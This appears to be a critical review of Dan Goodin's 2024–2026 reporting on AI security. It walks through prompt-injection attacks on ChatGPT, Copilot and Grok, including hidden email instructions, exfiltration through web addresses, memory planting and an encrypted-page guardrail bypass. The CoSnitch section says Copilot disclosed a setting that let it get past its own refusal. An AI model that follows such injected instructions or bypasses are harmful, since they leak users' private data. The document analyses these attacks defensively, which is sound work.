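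A year earlier, in January 2024, Goodin had written that ChatGPT was leaking the private conversations of unrelated users. Slashdot's *ChatGPT is Leaking Passwords From Private Conversations of Its Users* quotes the opening of his story. His evidence for the apparent leak was seven screenshots from a reader who had found unfamiliar conversations in his chat history. Two showed usernames and passwords that seemed to come from a support system for a pharmacy's prescription drug portal.

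OpenAI disputed the story within a day or so. It told BGR and other outlets that Ars Technica had published before OpenAI finished its investigation, and that the reporting was "unfortunately inaccurate". OpenAI said someone had stolen the reader's login details and used his account to hold the strange conversations. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT leaks personal data* quotes a fuller explanation that OpenAI gave to Ars Technica, saying that the conversations had come from Sri Lanka and that the pattern matched services that pool accounts to give people free access to ChatGPT.

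Ars Technica updated its story with this explanation, and other sites that had repeated the original version also corrected theirs. The reader, who lived in Brooklyn, wasn't convinced. He said he had a strong password that he used nowhere else, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT user discovers chat histories from unrelated users*. ChatGPT didn't offer two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) or a list of recent logins, so he had no easy way to check.

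OpenAI's explanation is more likely, because it accounts for the logins from Sri Lanka, but only OpenAI had the records. Either way, Goodin's opening claimed more than his evidence supported. He could tell from the screenshots that a stranger's conversations had appeared in an account, but not whether ChatGPT or an intruder had put them there. Goodin did attribute the claim to the screenshots, and there was a case for publishing quickly, since a real leak would have put other users at risk while OpenAI investigated. He could have warned them just as quickly by reporting what the reader had found without stating a cause.

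### Doubts about an AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Anthropic said that at the peak of the attack the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, a speed no human team could match. The company also said that it had improved its systems for detecting such attacks and would publish more case studies to help defenders. It acknowledged that fully autonomous attacks were probably still out of reach.

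Goodin's story focused on the doubters. Ben's Bites' *Some experts question Anthropic's claims of cyberattack breakthroughs using its tools* lists it under his name and says in a summary that well-intentioned hackers were reporting only modest gains from AI. One of his sources, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe that attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", a remark that TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeated. Tentler asked why the models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had so much trouble.

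Tentler's question is a good one, but if he took the 90% figure from Anthropic's announcement, he changed what it meant. Anthropic had estimated how much of the work the AI did. A model can do most of the work in an operation and still fail at many steps. A well-funded group also has more time than most researchers to find requests that a model will accept.

Other critics objected to the lack of evidence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the security expert Kevin Beaumont faulted Anthropic for publishing no "indicators of compromise", traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. This criticism was more damaging, because without such traces outsiders couldn't confirm the attack or judge how much of it the AI had carried out, and defenders had little they could use. Daniel Card, another researcher, called the announcement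 "a marketing stunt". Anthropic had an interest in making its models look powerful, but it was also admitting that spies had misused its product. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested a political motive, telling a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, according to The Stack.

Goodin was right to ask people outside a company about its claims for its own product, as he had with BEAST in 2011. The doubts about Anthropic's evidence didn't depend on how good the models were, but the claim that AI gave hackers only modest help described the models of 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

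## AI agents and the limits of guardrails, 2026

By 2026 the main chatbots had become agents, which are LLMs that can use tools, such as a web browser, the user's email account or a place to run small programs, without asking permission at every step. This change made prompt injection more dangerous than in the memory attacks of 2024.

In his 2026 coverage, Goodin repeatedly argued that LLMs can't separate their users' instructions from other text they read, and that guardrails don't fix this weakness. Guardrails are checks that block a harmful request or action, and each one developers add stops only a particular attack. Goodin compared this to putting a rail on a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

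The comparison is slightly unfair to the developers, because engineers know how to bank a road, while nobody has yet shown how to build an LLM that always keeps instructions separate from other text. But developers do choose which tools to give a model with this weakness, and several still connected such models to people's private email.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In January the example was a pair of attacks on ChatGPT by the security company Radware. *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes the first, which worked on people who had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sent the victim an email with instructions in tiny or white text. When the victim later asked ChatGPT's Deep Research function to go through their inbox, it read the hidden instructions and sent private information to the attacker. Radware called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't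 have to open the email or click on anything.

The information went out from OpenAI's servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* pointed out that security software on the victim's computer or an employer's network therefore couldn't detect the theft.

Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). ShadowLeak sent stolen data out inside a web address, much as Rehberger's memory attack had. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering addresses, so it could open them only exactly as it found them.

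In September Radware reported a way round this, which it called ZombieAgent. OpenAI had restricted what ChatGPT could write into an address, but the choice of which address to open can also carry information, so data still got out in much smaller pieces. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reported that Radware could also plant instructions in the agent's long-term memory, allowing the attack to continue after the original conversation ended. OpenAI fixed the new flaw in mid-December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

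This is good evidence for Goodin's argument. The first fix worked as OpenAI designed it to, but within about two months the same researchers achieved the same result without breaking the new rule. Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice president of threat intelligence, called ZombieAgent a sign of "a critical structural weakness" in agent platforms, in a statement quoted in eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. Radware has a reason to describe the problem as structural because it sells security products, but it had also just demonstrated the point twice.

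Flaws also return in conventional software, as one did at Keeper, but Keeper could end the problem by removing the faulty feature. OpenAI can't stop ChatGPT from reading text written by strangers, because that is most of what people want Deep Research to do.

### Two Copilots

Two more demonstrations became public in August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica story about Grok. It also mentions an attack earlier the same week on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that businesses connect to their email, chats and files. In that attack, a secret input caused Copilot to reveal a password.

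SC Media describes the Copilot attack in only one sentence, which is too little to identify it with confidence. The date fits CoSnitch, a chain of flaws found by the security company Varonis, which Microsoft patched and disclosed on 18 August. But the product is different, because CoSnitch affected only Copilot Personal, a separate version of the assistant, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data on a Single Link* also found nothing in Varonis's report about the business version. SC Media either meant a different attack or named the wrong Copilot.

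CoSnitch is still relevant to the argument because of how Varonis found it. The researchers kept asking Copilot why it couldn't run a command on its own. Copilot was right to refuse, but while explaining why, it named an undocumented setting that would let it do so. After that, one click on a link was enough to expose a victim's inbox, calendar and cloud storage, as Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot revealed its own flaw, one link read your inbox* reported.

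Varonis had told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, so the fix took about eight months. In the meantime, Varonis found another chain of flaws, SearchLeak, which, unlike CoSnitch, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single click could expose emails, calendar entries and files. The Next Web (2026) noted that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it.

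### Grok and the encrypted page

The attack on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is much better documented. Rony Utevsky, lead researcher at the security company Adversa, developed it. In the demonstration, a user asks Grok to summarise an ordinary-looking web page that contains encrypted text, the key and a request to decrypt the text.

Grok's guardrail scans the page as text and finds nothing to block, because the attacker's instructions are encrypted and the scanner doesn't run the code needed to decrypt them. Grok then runs that code, so the instructions appear in its own output, which it treats as more trustworthy than text on someone else's web page. It follows them and sends the user's information to the attacker as part of a web address. Utevsky compared the weakness to SQL injection, an old database attack in which a program fails to distinguish its own query from text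 an attacker typed into a form.

The attack stole the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts. The prompts came only from the current conversation, although "chat histories" in the title of Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) could suggest everything the user had ever typed. One conversation can still be very private, and the one in Adversa's demonstration was about the user's health. The attack was "zero-click" in that the user saw no warning and approved nothing, but the user did have to send Grok to the attacker's page, whereas a ShadowLeak email arrived by itself.

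Adversa tried the attack about 20 times from June onwards and succeeded in roughly 40% of cases, according to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026). With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be as low as 20% or as high as 60%. The other attempts failed because Grok made mistakes in the decryption, and no guardrail blocked any of them. If that is typical, making Grok better at running code, with no other change, would make it more vulnerable to the attack.

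Adversa reported the attack to xAI on 3 June, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published the next day. SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, did not respond to The Register's questions for its article *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*.

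Adversa withheld the working text of the attack, and nobody had reported abuse of it. Publishing was reasonable in these circumstances. Unlike in the Keeper case, there was no fix and no sign of one, so not publishing would mainly have protected xAI. Users at least learned that asking Grok to summarise an unfamiliar page could expose their conversation.

This case supports a harsher criticism than Goodin's. He complained that developers add guardrails when they should fix the underlying flaw, but eleven weeks after the report, xAI had done neither.

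### How far better models help

The Register also reported that the leading models had become better at dealing with indirect prompt injection, "though the issue is far from resolved". Adversa's results also suggest improvement. In June, it used encrypted text to get Google's Gemini, too, to produce weapon instructions that the model would normally refuse to give. By August the success rate had fallen sharply, although Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. Google may not have been responding to this attack, because Adversa never reported it. Google's disclosure programme excludes attempts to make a model break its own content rules.

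Adversa also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, flagged the injected text. In doing so, the model made a distinction that LLMs can't make, according to the strict version of Goodin's argument. It would be more accurate to say that LLMs make this distinction unreliably, and that some are now much more reliable than others.

How much this helps depends on whether one is thinking about a single user or an attacker with many targets. If an attack works with probability $p$ each time, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

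$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that fails to stop one attack in 200 is a huge improvement on Grok's two in five, and any one person could use it for a long time without trouble. But someone who sends the same malicious email to 1,000 users of that model has a better than 99% chance of robbing at least one of them, and if those users all work for one company, a single success may be all the attacker needs.

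Theoretical work gives reason to doubt that filters will ever block every attack. A filter that checks every prompt has to be smaller and quicker than the model behind it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and her colleagues showed that any safety system that uses less computation than the model will always have vulnerabilities, as Quanta Magazine reported in December 2025. Roughly, an attacker can hide a request inside a puzzle that the model has the resources to solve and the filter doesn't. The Grok attack was similar but cruder, because decrypting a page takes very little computing power and the scanner did no decrypting.

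The result is the nearest thing to a proof of Goodin's view of guardrails. It establishes that holes exist, but not that criminals can find them easily. It also applies only to filters that try to recognise dangerous text, and there are other ways to protect a user.

Utevsky told The Register that the data theft from Grok wouldn't work on Gemini, because programs that Gemini runs can't access outside websites. The encrypted text could still trick the model, but the model couldn't send data out by that route. Adversa similarly recommends that developers have an agent read untrusted material in a separate compartment, without tools or passwords, and ask the user before contacting a new destination. If no user is present, the system should refuse. Adversa sells a product that applies such controls, but the advice makes sense without it.

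Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported a broader form of this view from security experts, who thought that established security practices and policy choices could largely control the risks of LLMs. If they are right, developers have a third option besides Goodin's two, which are adding guardrails and fixing the underlying flaw. They can leave the flaw in place and keep sensitive data out of the agent's reach. This makes the agent less useful, since people connect it to their email so that it can act on what it reads.

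### ReLeak and the uneven record of fixes

These controls work only if developers build them properly. On 3 December 2026 the security company Cato disclosed ReLeak, three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like ShadowLeak, all three began with an email the victim never opened. Copilot processed the email while answering an ordinary request, then leaked data through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the place where Copilot runs code, but the block failed.

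Microsoft had fixed all three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, before the public heard of them, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The hackers in Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) were Cato's researchers, but the full headline could suggest real attacks because it refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

Cato's team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". The image address is the most telling detail, because a different company's assistant was still vulnerable to a version of that method more than three years after Rehberger first reported it to OpenAI. Microsoft had ample warning about this way of extracting data, and neither better models nor the difficulty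 of separating instructions from text explains why it still worked.

Companies also differ in how seriously they take such reports. In July 2026 the security company LayerX described an attack called BioShocking on browsers with built-in AI agents. Only OpenAI fixed it fully. Anthropic's patch for its Chrome plugin didn't entirely stop the demonstrated attack, and Perplexity closed the report without fixing anything, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*. A partial defence is worth having, and users of OpenAI's browser were better protected than users of Perplexity's. Goodin's argument is weakest if readers take it to mean that all these efforts are equally futile.

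It does get the direction of the work right. In nearly all these cases, a researcher found a way to make the model follow a stranger's instructions, the developer blocked it, and the model would still follow such instructions if someone found another way.

### OpenClaw and Firefox

Goodin also covered a flaw with a more ordinary cause, catalogued as CVE-2026-33579, in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. It let someone with limited access gain an administrator's powers. Programmers have corrected mistakes like this for decades, and a corrected permission check stays corrected, unlike a guardrail against prompt injection. But the consequences were worse in an agent, because whoever controls it can use every account and file its owner has connected.

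Goodin covered Mozilla's use of AI to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla said that Mythos, a model from Anthropic, had found 271 vulnerabilities. This claim is more credible than Anthropic's espionage announcement of the previous November, because Mozilla could check each finding against its own code and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its browser.

The 271 vulnerabilities in one browser are hard to reconcile with the modest gains that hackers described in Goodin's November story, although the count doesn't show how many were serious or how many a criminal could have used. Whether the discovery is good news for Firefox users depends on who searches the browser's public code first. Mozilla can repair what Mythos finds, but an attacker with a similar model could search the code too.

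The OpenClaw and Firefox stories, like those about ChatGPT and Grok, are about particular products and what someone can do to them. We found no statement by Goodin on the wider risks of AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems, and no stories of his from September to December 2026.
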